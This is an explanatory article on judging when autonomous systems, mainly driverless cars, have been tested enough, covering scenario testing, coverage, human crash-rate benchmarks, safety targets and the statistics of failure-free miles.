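# How much testing is enough before an autonomous system is deployed

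## What is being tested, and why passing tests may not be enough

An autonomous decision system takes readings from its surroundings and selects an action, often within a fraction of a second, without a person checking each choice. Driverless cars are the best-known example. Others are systems that shut down a nuclear reactor when its readings leave a safe range, pumps that adjust a diabetic patient's insulin dose, and airliner equipment that orders a climb or descent to prevent a mid-air collision.

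An autonomous system can kill someone if it makes a wrong choice, so before it is released somebody has to judge whether its makers have tested it enough. Tests cover only a sample of the situations the system will meet. A developer can see it pass a million tests and still know little about how it will behave in a situation nobody thought to include.

Much of the public evidence on this problem comes from driving, and regulators have begun to act on it. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations vehicle forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must support their case with simulation, track testing and real-world trials, and the system must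 drive at least as well as a competent human.

### From sensor to brake

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that, while engaged, does the whole driving task without a human driver. The driverless-taxi company Waymo (2026) builds its sixth-generation system around four kinds of sensor. Cameras capture colour and the information needed to interpret a scene, such as traffic lights and signs, though dirt or heavy rain can limit their view. Lidar builds a three-dimensional picture using laser beams it sends out, so it works in the dark. Radar tracks the distance and speed of objects through rain and snow, and microphones pick up sirens, often before the emergency vehicle is visible.

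Software then turns these streams into a description of the road. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one network that combines camera, lidar and radar readings over time into a set of objects. A second network, trained on images and text, handles rare scenes where geometry is a poor guide. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the lane beside it may be physically clear, but the right move may be to turn round. A third component uses both networks' outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate trajectories for the car. Separate onboard software checks those trajectories.

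Control, the last stage, turns the chosen trajectory into steering, braking and acceleration. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, distinguishes tactical functions such as overtaking, which take seconds, from operational ones such as emergency braking, which take milliseconds.

A mistake in one stage of this chain can affect the stages after it. If the sensors detect a car half a second late, a correct braking command also comes half a second late. A later stage can also make up for an earlier mistake. For example, a cautious planner may leave enough room to allow for a poor prediction. Testing each stage on its own therefore cannot show whether the whole car is safe.

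### A car cuts in ahead

Suppose an automated car is travelling along a motorway at 100 km/h when a car in the next lane, doing 60 km/h, moves into its path 20 metres ahead. This example can illustrate most of the terms used in testing.

The *operating domain* (operational design domain in standards) is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is designed to work. If the domain is dry motorways in daylight, the system need not handle another car cutting in on ice at night. It must still recognise when it reaches the edge of its domain, and under the EU regulation it must then bring the car to a safe stop.

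A *scenario* describes how a situation unfolds over time. Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, summarise a common scheme with three levels of detail. "Another car cuts in" is a functional scenario. It becomes a logical scenario once someone names the parameters and their ranges, and a *concrete scenario* once every parameter has a fixed value and a machine can run it.

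Researchers choose how many parameters to use when describing a cut-in. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) uses two, the gap between the cars at the lane change and how fast that gap is changing. *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk* (2025) uses four, and takes realistic values for them from 2,916 real cut-ins in HighD, a set of recordings of German motorway traffic. Neither description includes whether the road is wet or whether a lorry hides the other car until the last moment.

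A *test case* supplies the starting state of the tested car and the movements of everything around it. The car's response is what the tester observes, and a pass/fail rule, which engineers call an oracle, gives the verdict. The EU regulation contains such a rule for cut-ins. It works with time to collision, meaning the gap divided by the closing speed. The car must avoid a crash whenever the time to collision, measured when the other vehicle is more than 30 cm into the lane, is greater than

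v / 2β + ρ + τ / 2

where v is the closing speed, β is the car's strongest braking (6 m/s² for most vehicles), ρ is the 0.1 seconds it takes to start braking and τ is the 0.3 seconds the brakes take to reach full force. The first term is the distance needed to shed the closing speed, v²/2β, divided by v to turn it into a time. In the example v is 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s, and the threshold comes to 1.18 seconds. A gap of 20 metres leaves 1.8 seconds, so a crash is a failure. Had the other car moved in at 10 metres, it would have left 0.9 seconds, and the regulation would no longer demand that the automated car avoid the crash. The rule also applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

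*Coverage* is the share of a defined set of conditions, parameter values or behaviours that the tests have exercised. A tester might divide gaps into nine bands and closing speeds into four, which makes 36 combinations. If 27 of them contain at least one test, coverage is 75%. The figure depends on which conditions the grid includes, so a grid that omits rain can reach 100% without any tests in the rain. Mühlenstädt and Bause observe that most coverage arguments are based on counting one factor at a time, or at most two or three together.

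*Exposure* is how often a situation occurs in real operation. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) defines it as the expected number of encounters per hour of driving. Analysts can count these encounters in recorded data, provided the data come from the conditions the system is designed for.

The *failure rate* is the expected number of specified failures per mile, hour or use. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing* estimates it for cut-ins by scoring each concrete scenario 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it does not, then weighting the score by how often that scenario occurs in real traffic. The weighted scores add up to the chance of a crash per cut-in, and multiplying that by the number of cut-ins per hour gives the crash rate per hour. If a car met two cut-ins an hour and crashed in one out of ten million, it would have one such crash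 every five million hours on average. Without the weighting, a batch of deliberately dangerous cut-ins might produce crashes in 5% of runs, but that figure would be almost useless for estimating the rate on the road.

### Where the tests run

Developers have four main settings for their tests, and as the settings become more realistic they become harder to control.

A software simulation computes the road, the traffic and usually the sensor readings. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) ranks this setting highest for control, since the tester can choose the map and the weather and stage situations too dangerous to try with people. A tester can run a cut-in, where another car moves into the lane just ahead, ten thousand times overnight, with a slightly shorter gap each time. But simulation cannot reveal a problem that depends on something the model leaves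 out, and it may include too few examples of some road features. Li and colleagues point out that CARLA, a widely used open simulator, has only two roundabouts across its ten built-in maps, so tests along random routes will rarely include one.

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect the car's real computer, and sometimes its real brakes or sensors, to a simulated road. This exposes faults that software-only simulation misses, such as an overloaded processor that delivers the braking command too late. Engineers can also deliberately cut a wire or corrupt a signal to see how the system responds. But the world outside the hardware is still simulated, so if the model of heavy rain is wrong, the computer is tested on inaccurate input.

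A test track adds real tyres, brakes and weather. A driver or a remotely guided dummy can perform the cut-in at a chosen gap, so testers can check whether the car stops in the distance the simulator predicted. But track tests are slow, and everyone on the track follows a script.

Public roads expose a system to situations nobody scripted, but they give the tester the least control. A tester can't make another driver cut in at 10 metres, or do it again after a software fix, and rare events may take enormous distances to appear. It also matters whether a human is supervising. Waymo argues that no amount of simulation, manual driving or driving with a test driver aboard can reproduce what its system meets when it drives fully autonomously. The company has an interest in saying so, because it had driven nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles by February 2026. Still, the argument has some merit,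 because a test driver who takes the wheel ends the episode before anyone learns how the system would have handled the rest of it.

### Why ordinary software testing falls short

With a conventional program, testers can measure which instructions and branches their tests have run, and they can usually expect a test that passed today to pass again tomorrow. This approach is less reliable for automated driving systems, for several reasons.

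One reason passing tests may not be enough is that nobody can list all the inputs. If each of the four parameters in the cut-in can take ten values, there are 10,000 concrete scenarios. Adding five more factors with ten values each (rain, light, road curvature, the type of vehicle, the position of a third car) brings the total to a billion. Even these scenarios cover only the factors somebody thought to include. The EU regulation therefore advises manufacturers not to limit the parameters of critical scenarios to values already found in databases.

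Other road users also react. Franco-Vivo (2025), in *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, simulated pedestrians beside a 99-metre stretch of two-lane road. Some stepped out at random. Others started to cross when the car came within a set distance, so the car's driving affected the situations it faced. When road users respond to the car, the course of a test isn't fixed in advance, and a replay of recorded traffic doesn't capture this. For example, two versions of the same software can start from an identical cut-in and face different situations three seconds later because one braked early and the driver cutting in used the extra space.

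Learned components add a further problem because their behaviour comes from numerical weights fitted to examples. An engineer cannot look up the line of code for "cut-in at 20 metres", and the components can fail in ordinary conditions after succeeding in hard ones. Li and colleagues tested eight open autopilots for two properties that most test methods assume. Rationality, as they define it, means that a system that passes a critical test also passes less critical ones. Determinacy means that a system that completes a manoeuvre from its starting point would also complete it from any point along the way. Most of the eight lacked these properties. A car might therefore handle a cut-in at 15 metres but hit the other vehicle at 25, so testers who save time by running only the hardest cases could miss such failures. Li and colleagues conclude that strong guarantees are impossible under the current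 state of the art. Eight open systems are a narrow basis for a claim about the whole industry, but a developer that relies on either property would need to show that its own system has it.

Retraining also complicates testing, because evidence gathered on the old version of a system does not automatically carry over to the new one. Waymo describes a cycle in which software flags poor driving in the company's road data, better alternatives become new training examples, and the improved system goes through simulation and a safety review before release. The system is retested because retraining changes weights that many behaviours share, so fixing how it responds to cars cutting in could alter how it responds to cyclists. Waymo gives no example of an update that made its driving worse, and how often this happens is unclear from its account.

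### Three meanings of "enough"

Engineers disagree about when to stop testing. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study across several companies, reports that some participants relied on measures of performance and coverage. One judged results against requirements written before the test campaign, another described mileage targets for each phase of a release, and another used human driving statistics as a benchmark. Part of this disagreement arises because "enough" covers three separate questions.

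*Has the developer tried the foreseeable situations?* Coverage is the extent to which the tests include them. For the cut-in, good coverage means testing every combination of gap and speed, including in the rain, at night, and with a motorcycle in place of a car. Industry has no settled standard for coverage. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a literature review carried out with practitioners, lists among the open questions how to define coverage targets and what level is realistically achievable. Even good coverage leaves a lot unknown, because passing one test per combination cannot distinguish a car that crashes in one cut-in per thousand from one that crashes in one per billion.

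Testing can show whether a system's failure rate is low enough only after someone has decided what rate is tolerable. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes a maximum failure rate, per unit of time in use, for each level of severity, which no functional scenario should exceed. Demonstrating a very low rate takes a lot of evidence, and could take billions of kilometres by road driving alone. A low average can also hide a bad failure in a rare situation, because rare situations barely affect the average.

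Li and colleagues describe two ways a test can mislead. False acceptance happens when the test is too easy. For example, a car that can go through a green light without changing speed passes whether it drives carefully or recklessly. False rejection happens when a car fails a test that no car could pass. They cite a manual analysis that found the simulated traffic at fault in 151 of 192 crashes generated by AV-Fuzzer, a tool that searches for dangerous situations. Trust in test results also depends on the simulator's credibility, meaning how far it has been shown to be fit for the particular claim it is used to support.

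The three can differ even in a rule designed to combine them. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for testing in simulated worlds, lets a tester stop when recent runs add almost no coverage and almost no new kinds of failure, the uncertainty around the estimated failure probability is small, and few runs contain simulator errors. A car that crashes in 5% of runs, always in the same ways, could meet all these conditions. The rule identifies when further runs would add little information, but whether a 5% crash rate is acceptable is a separate decision.

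### The order of the work

That decision comes first, because a developer who has seen the results will be tempted to choose a standard that those results meet. The developer sets a safety target and calculates how much failure-free operation would demonstrate it. The developer then describes the operating domain, builds a catalogue of scenarios from it, measures how much of the catalogue the tests cover, and estimates what the catalogue has missed. Simulation follows, first to find failures and then to estimate how often they would occur on the road. The developer checks the simulator against reality, and the people responsible judge how much the case for release can rely on it. They assemble everything into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If the case is sound, release begins with a small fleet, and the developer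 compares its crash rate on the road with the rate that the tests predicted.

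## Setting the safety target

An acceptance criterion is a condition, set before testing, that the evidence must meet for the system to be released. It must define which events count as failures, how often they may happen per mile or per hour, and in what driving conditions, so "as safe as a human driver" is not specific enough.

Regulators mostly let manufacturers set their own safety targets. The European Commission's 2022 regulation tells manufacturers to define their own criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of "competently and carefully driven" manual vehicles and the state of the art. The UN rules of June 2026 also rely more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring after release than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to meeting notes published with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. For automated valet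 parking, however, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* has the approval authority set the pass/fail criteria and requires the car to avoid every collision with anything on or entering its path. This is reasonable in a car park, where the regulation caps the speed at 30 km/h. On a motorway, another driver can cut in too close for any car to stop in time, so the target there has to allow for some crashes.

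### What to compare the system with

Aviation uses an absolute rate. Under US and European guidance for large airliners, a catastrophic failure condition should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived this limit from the historical record, in which airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours and system failures caused about a tenth of those, or one per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share. The one-in-a-billion limit therefore applies to a single failure condition, and the limit for all the systems together is about one in ten million flight hours.

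The European Commission suggests an absolute limit for automated vehicles of one death per ten million hours of operation, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. The limit is indicative, and manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. Converting it to miles requires an average speed. At 30 mph, ten million hours is 300 million miles, which allows 0.33 deaths per 100 million miles. The US average in 2024 was 1.19, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026). At 60 mph, the same hourly limit would be twice as strict per mile.

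A developer can instead use the human average as the target. The data are public, and beating the average would mean fewer deaths. But the average includes drunk drivers. NHTSA attributes 0.36 of the 1.19 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles to crashes involving an alcohol-impaired driver. Subtracting them leaves 0.83, so a system 10% safer than the average, at 1.07, would still have a death rate 29% higher than that of sober driving. The 0.83 is rough and somewhat too low, because it leaves out sober drivers killed by drunk ones but still counts the miles that drunk drivers covered.

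A competent and careful driver is a more demanding comparison, but nobody keeps crash statistics for careful drivers, so engineers build a model of one. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, includes one for cut-ins. The modeled driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The European Commission's cut-in rule allows an automated car 0.1 seconds to start braking, although the timing starts at a slightly different moment than in the UN model. A regulator can therefore hold a machine to a higher standard than a careful person where the machine is able to meet it.

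Waymo's reference driver is a model called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". It is never drunk, drowsy or looking at a phone, and it starts to react once the situation departs far enough from what a driver would have expected. Engineers recreate a conflict in simulation, put the model in the automated car's place, and compare whether each crashes and how hard. No real person is always attentive, so this is a higher standard than the average driver. It has two weaknesses as an acceptance criterion. It tests how well the car responds to dangers created by other road users, but provides little information about how often the car creates danger itself. Also, Waymo built the model it uses to judge its own system, so outsiders need to check the model too.

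Standards and regulations most often use the phrase "absence of unreasonable risk". The European Commission defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk, for occupants and other road users, higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the phrase to a car's behaviour in traffic. Its definition covers both failing to avoid a hazard and creating one, for example by braking so hard that the car behind runs into it. The phrase itself contains no number, so a developer who adopts it still has to turn it into rates.

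### How often people crash

The table gives US rates for 2024. They are the crash and vehicle counts from NHTSA and the non-profit National Safety Council, divided by the 3.294 trillion miles Americans drove that year.

| Severity | Crashes per 100 million miles | Vehicles in crashes per 100 million miles | Miles per vehicle in a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 1.10 | 1.69 | 59 million |
| Injury | 51 | 93 | 1.1 million |
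| All police-reported | 188 | 332 | 301,000 |
| All, including unreported (National Safety Council estimate) | 398 | 707 | 141,000 |

A collision between two cars is one crash but involves two vehicles. The operator of an automated fleet counts a crash whenever one of its cars is in one, so its figures should be compared with the number of human-driven vehicles in crashes. Using the number of crashes instead would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

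Including unreported crashes more than doubles the total. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) cites an NHTSA estimate that 60% of property-damage-only crashes are not reported to police. If that still holds, the 4.47 million such crashes that police recorded in 2024 represent about 11.2 million. Adding the injury and fatal crashes gives 12.9 million. The National Safety Council estimates 13.1 million.

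### How the benchmark moves

Fleet operators' own counts include much smaller events. The Waymo paper counted every contact, including a touch between vehicles at under 2 mph and a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car, and it warned against comparing such counts with police-reported crashes. To address this mismatch, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) applies the narrowest and broadest plausible definitions of a police-reportable crash to the operators' reports. It also compares human and automated crashes only from the same period and operating domain.

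The human crash rate can vary enormously with the definition of a crash. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes a study of human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco that estimated one crash per 15,414 miles, and one per 85,027 miles for crashes with a meaningful risk of injury. The first figure is about twenty times the national rate at which vehicles are in police-reported crashes. Dense city streets and the inclusion of minor contacts each account for some of the gap. The paper also criticises assumptions in the study that make human drivers look worse than they are. An automated fleet with one crash of any kind per 100,000 miles would look much safer than human drivers if compared with the ride-hail figure, but much less safe if compared with the police-reported one.

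Death rates also vary by state. In the first half of 2026, the US traffic death rate was 1.02 per 100 million miles, compared with 0.88 in Illinois (FOX 32 Chicago, *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026*, 2026) and 0.62 in Minnesota (FOX 9, *Minnesota traffic deaths rise in first half of 2026*, 2026). A system with a death rate 25% below the national average would be 23% above Minnesota's average.

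Road type affects both how often people get hurt and who they are. Motorways have few junctions and almost no pedestrians, so a motorway-only system should not get credit for beating an average that includes city streets. NHTSA found that pedestrians, cyclists and others outside vehicles made up 31% of deaths on urban roads and 9% on rural ones. Death rates also vary by vehicle type. In NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024*, the occupant death rate per 100 million miles is 1.05 for passenger cars and 28 for motorcycles. A robotaxi is likely to be compared with a national average that includes motorcyclists' deaths.

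Human driving also changes over time. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the 2025 death rate at 1.10, down from 1.19 the year before. Newer cars raise the standard as well. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. The study found that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the whole driving population and 90% fewer than cars with the latest driver assistance. These figures imply that the newer cars had roughly a fifth fewer injury claims than the whole population. A target that ignores this difference may compare the automated car with vehicles that its customers would not have been driving.

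A national average crash rate is a poor default target. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) lists driving environment, vehicle age and severity definitions among the reasons national figures often do not match the fleet under study. A developer should use records from the streets, hours and vehicle types in its own operating domain where they exist, and write down any adjustments before seeing its own results.

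### A worked example

Suppose a developer plans a robotaxi service in an American city and has only the national figures. It takes the rate at which human-driven vehicles are in crashes, then applies a safety margin:

target rate = human rate × (1 − margin)

Based on the alcohol figures, a 10% margin would leave the system less safe than sober drivers. The developer chooses 50%, which would mean 0.60 deaths per 100 million miles. That is about 28% below the rough figure for sober driving, which leaves some room for errors in the benchmark.

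The developer needs another source for serious injuries, because the NHTSA overview does not separate them from minor ones. The example assumes that one in twenty vehicles involved in injury crashes is in a crash that seriously injures someone. That proportion is invented, and a real developer would take it from local crash records.

| Severity | Human rate per 100 million miles | Target per 100 million miles | Miles per crash at the target |
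|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 1.69 | 0.84 | 118 million |
| Serious injury (assumed share) | 4.7 | 2.3 | 43 million |
| All police-reported | 332 | 166 | 600,000 |

The developer needs all three targets because a car can meet one and miss another. A car that brakes sharply at every shadow might have few fatal crashes but many rear-end collisions, so it would meet the target for fatal crashes and miss the one for all crashes. A car that drives smoothly but sometimes fails to see pedestrians could meet the target for all crashes and still kill too many people.

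If the city is in Minnesota, the developer should scale the fatal-crash target by the ratio of the state death rate to the national one, 0.62 to 1.02. This lowers the target to 0.51 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or one per 195 million miles. The margin is the same, but the system now has to drive 65% farther between fatal crashes. Showing that it meets this target takes many times 195 million miles of driving.

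### Is better than average safe enough?

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American policy research institute, argued in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) that waiting for nearly perfect automated cars would lead to more deaths. They compared releasing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in almost all of the hundreds of possible futures they considered, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more over several decades.

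On current figures, if automated cars drove a tenth of American miles and were 10% safer than average, about 390 fewer people would die each year. Each year of delay gives up that reduction in deaths, and the cars can keep improving after release.

The calculation assumes that the cars replace average driving. If they replaced only sober drivers, with a death rate of 0.83, the same cars on the same miles would cause about 800 extra deaths a year. The RAND argument is therefore much stronger for a system that is 50% better than average than for one that is 10% better, because the 50% better system would save lives whichever drivers it replaced.

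Early release could also set the technology back if it leads to a shocking crash. Liu and colleagues describe how a robotaxi run by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023 and dragged her about 20 feet. They also cite a survey in which only 13% of US drivers said they would trust riding in an automated vehicle. If bad publicity delays adoption by several years, some of the lives that early release was meant to save are lost.

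Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, objects to using an average as the safety target. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) and later work with the law professor William Widen, he argues that a good overall record does not excuse negligent driving. A person who runs a red light and kills someone is not excused by twenty years of safe driving, and Koopman would hold a computer driver to the same duty of care. Defenders of the average target reply that courts can compensate victims of negligence without keeping a life-saving system off the road. This is a good reply for an isolated mistake, but it is weaker if the developer knew before release that the car ran red lights, because the developer then chose to accept those deaths.

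US road deaths in 2024 illustrate Koopman's concern about shifting risk onto pedestrians. Of the 39,254 people who died, 7,080 were pedestrians. If automated cars replaced all human driving, halved all other road deaths and doubled pedestrian deaths, total deaths would fall by 23%. The system would meet a target of 20% better than average, even though 7,080 more pedestrians would die each year. The European Commission's definition of unreasonable risk would not by itself rule this out, because it refers to the overall level of risk. However, the same regulation forbids prioritizing the protection of people inside the vehicle over that of people outside it.

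A separate safety target for pedestrians would take even longer to verify than one for all road deaths, because pedestrian deaths are rarer, at about one per 465 million miles. Comparing the mix of crashes can give an earlier warning. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the types of crashes that automated and human-driven vehicles have. This can show that an unusually large share involves pedestrians, even when an operator does not publish its mileage. But the share can also be larger because other kinds of crashes have become less common, so it justifies an investigation but does not prove that pedestrians are at greater risk.

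The objection most specific to software is that the same failure can repeat across a fleet. When one person misjudges a cyclist, other drivers are unaffected, but a fault in an automated driving system is in every car that runs the same version. Koopman compares this with a defective part, which a manufacturer has to recall even if the car is safe on average. The usual reply is that a company can also correct the whole fleet at once, whereas each human driver has to learn separately. That is true if the company finds the fault quickly and the update does not break something else. An acceptance criterion can require the company to stop the affected cars until it has a fix.

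None of these objections requires waiting for a nearly perfect car. A developer could require a large margin over the local human average, separate limits for pedestrians and cyclists, and no known failures in situations that a careful driver handles routinely. Liu and colleagues propose a similar standard that combines an estimate of the overall crash rate with a test of basic driving skills, modelled on a human licence test. They cite a finding that over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes happen without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This suggests that a criterion limited to rare emergencies would miss most crashes, although it does not prove that the cars drive carelessly, since most driving is also ordinary.

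The two sides would still disagree about a system that met the overall target but failed the pedestrian one. In the example above, keeping it off the road would lead to a net loss of about 9,000 lives a year, while releasing it would kill thousands of pedestrians who would otherwise have lived. Kalra and Groves's reasoning supports releasing it, and Koopman's supports holding it back. The decision depends heavily on how long the pedestrian problem would take to fix, because far fewer people would die during a two-month delay than a ten-year one.

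## Calculating how much failure-free operation the target requires

Once a developer has set a target failure rate, it can calculate how far its cars must drive without a failure to show that they meet it. If the target is a rate of deaths, the cars must drive hundreds of millions of miles without one. Showing a modest improvement over human drivers takes billions of miles.

### The zero-failure bound

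Let p be the chance of a failure in one mile. If every mile is an independent trial with the same p, the chance of driving n miles without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

The approximation is extremely close when p is small.

A clean record might still be luck. To guard against this, the developer makes n so large that a car with failure rate p would rarely get through the test. If the developer wants confidence C, such as 95%, it allows a lucky pass with probability 1 − C. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives

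n = −ln(1 − C) / p

At 95% confidence, the numerator is about 3.0, so the cars must drive without a failure for about three times the average distance between failures at the rate the developer wants to rule out.

The US death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles, close to the estimate of 1.10 for 2025. With p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, the formula gives 275 million miles without a death at 95% confidence and 422 million at 99%.

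If a car drives 275 million miles without a death, the 95% upper confidence bound on its death rate is 1.09 per 100 million miles. A car with that death rate or a higher one would complete those miles without a death at most 5% of the time. This does not mean that the car has a 95% chance of being safer than a human driver, because that chance also depends on what its developer knew about it before the test.

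If one person dies during the test, the developer needs the distance at which a car with rate p would have at most one death only 5% of the time:

e^(−pn) × (1 + pn) = 0.05

With one death, the solution is pn = 4.74, which corresponds to 435 million miles. Two deaths would raise the required distance to 578 million miles. The developer has to choose its stopping rule before testing starts. Suppose it plans to drive 275 million miles, records one death, and then extends the test to 435 million. A car no safer than a human driver now has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

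The zero-failure test also rejects many good cars. A car with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and one with a tenth of the human rate has a 74% chance. The robotaxi developer in the earlier example chose a target 50% below the human rate. A car that only just meets that target will fail a zero-failure test of it 95% of the time, so the developer has to build a car that beats the target by a wide margin.

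| Severity | Miles per crash at the target | Miles needed with no crash | Miles needed with one crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 118 million | 354 million | 560 million |
| Serious injury (assumed share) | 43 million | 129 million | 204 million |
| All police-reported | 600,000 | 1.8 million | 2.9 million |

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that failures are independent from one mile to the next, that the failure rate is constant, that test conditions match service conditions, and that nobody changes the system. For a car, these assumptions are at best approximately true.

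Miles are not independent when many cars encounter the same hazard at once. If a fault appears only in thick fog, a hundred cars in one city may all encounter it on the same morning, and their miles on clear days do not test it. One crash may also kill several people, so the formula fits fatal crashes better than deaths. Within a single car, successive decisions are at best approximately independent, as Salako and Muhammad (2026) note in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*.

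The failure rate also varies from mile to mile. A busy junction at night is more dangerous than an empty motorway at noon. The formula can still bound the average rate if the developer tests in the same mix of conditions that the service will meet. If a fifth of the service's miles will be at night and the developer tests only by day, 275 million failure-free miles provide no evidence about the night miles.

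Lorenzo Strigini, who has worked on this problem since the early 1990s, accepts that these assumptions are normally wrong. In a mailing-list discussion (Strigini, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*), he still defends the calculation as a check on claims of great safety. If a company has driven too few miles to support its claim even when every mile counts as relevant evidence, the claim is overoptimistic.

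### Why a modest improvement takes billions of miles

The best-known version of this calculation is in RAND's 2016 report *Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock. It imagines a test fleet of 100 cars driving 24 hours a day, all year, at an average of 25 mph. The fleet would cover about 22 million miles a year. For comparison, Google's fleet of 55 cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode from 2009 to 2015, with 11 crashes. The table shows how far the imagined fleet would have to drive, using human rates for 2013.

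| What the driving must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The car's own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
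| A rate below the human one, if the car is really 20% better | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

At the human rate, 96 deaths would be expected in 8.8 billion miles. The random variation in a count is roughly its square root, so 96 deaths are enough to estimate the death rate to within 20% at 95% confidence.

Showing an improvement is hard because the developer has to detect a small difference between two low death rates. Over 5 billion miles, a car with the same death rate as human drivers would average about 54 deaths, and a car 20% safer would average about 43. But a count that averages 43 commonly varies by six or seven either way. If the safer car has its average of 43 deaths, the difference of 11 is just large enough to be convincing. About half the time it will have more, and the test will fail to show the improvement.

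Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculate the distance that gives the safer car an 80% chance of passing:

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − λ))²

Here λ is the car's death rate and h is the human one. The number 1.645 sets the 95% confidence and 0.842 sets the 80% chance of success. Demonstrating a 20% improvement takes 11 billion miles. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, halving the difference roughly quadruples the distance. A 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years for the 100-car fleet. Even a car that halves the death rate would need more than a billion miles.

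These figures are, if anything, too low, because they are calculated as if the human death rate were known and fixed. The rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. However, a regulator might only require evidence that a car is at most slightly worse than human drivers, which takes fewer miles to show if the car is in fact better.

Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot show before release that autonomous vehicles are safe in terms of deaths and injuries. They recommend adding methods such as simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies, along with regulations that can change as evidence comes in. They warn that even all of these together may not establish whether the vehicles are safe.

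The fleet of 100 cars is the easiest part of the argument to attack. Derek Jones, whom Strigini was answering, called the 400-year figure silly and pointed out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Fleets have grown a great deal since 2016, as Waymo's nearly 200 million driverless miles show. Strigini replied that RAND was asking whether a car is safe enough to allow mass use. Using 100,000 cars to find out would expose the public to the risk before the question was settled.

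### The approval trap

To show that an automated car is safer than a human driver, a developer needs billions of kilometres of driving. It can realistically get them only from a large fleet on public roads, which it can't deploy without approval. The engineers Wachenfeld and Winner call this problem the approval trap.

The trap applies only to cars without a human driver. When a car has a driver, its maker can test whether the driver can correct the car's mistakes, and otherwise rely on the ordinary skill of drivers. Mühlenstädt and Bause explain in their summary of the argument that without a driver, the maker must show that the system itself can handle everything the human used to manage.

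In *How to Address the Approval Trap for Autonomous Vehicles*, Winner (2015) uses mathematics similar to RAND's, dividing the test distance by the average distance the car travels between two events, such as fatal crashes. The result is the expected number of events in the test. The car's chance of finishing the test without an event is 37% if this number is 1 and 5% if it is 3. A car that is ten times safer therefore has to be driven ten times as far to demonstrate its safety with the same confidence. Wachenfeld and Winner propose finding critical scenarios and running many of them in simulation, but this only works if the simulator is credible.

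### From airliners to reactors

Aviation engineers reached similar conclusions decades earlier, because their limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is even stricter. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that even a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this limit would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

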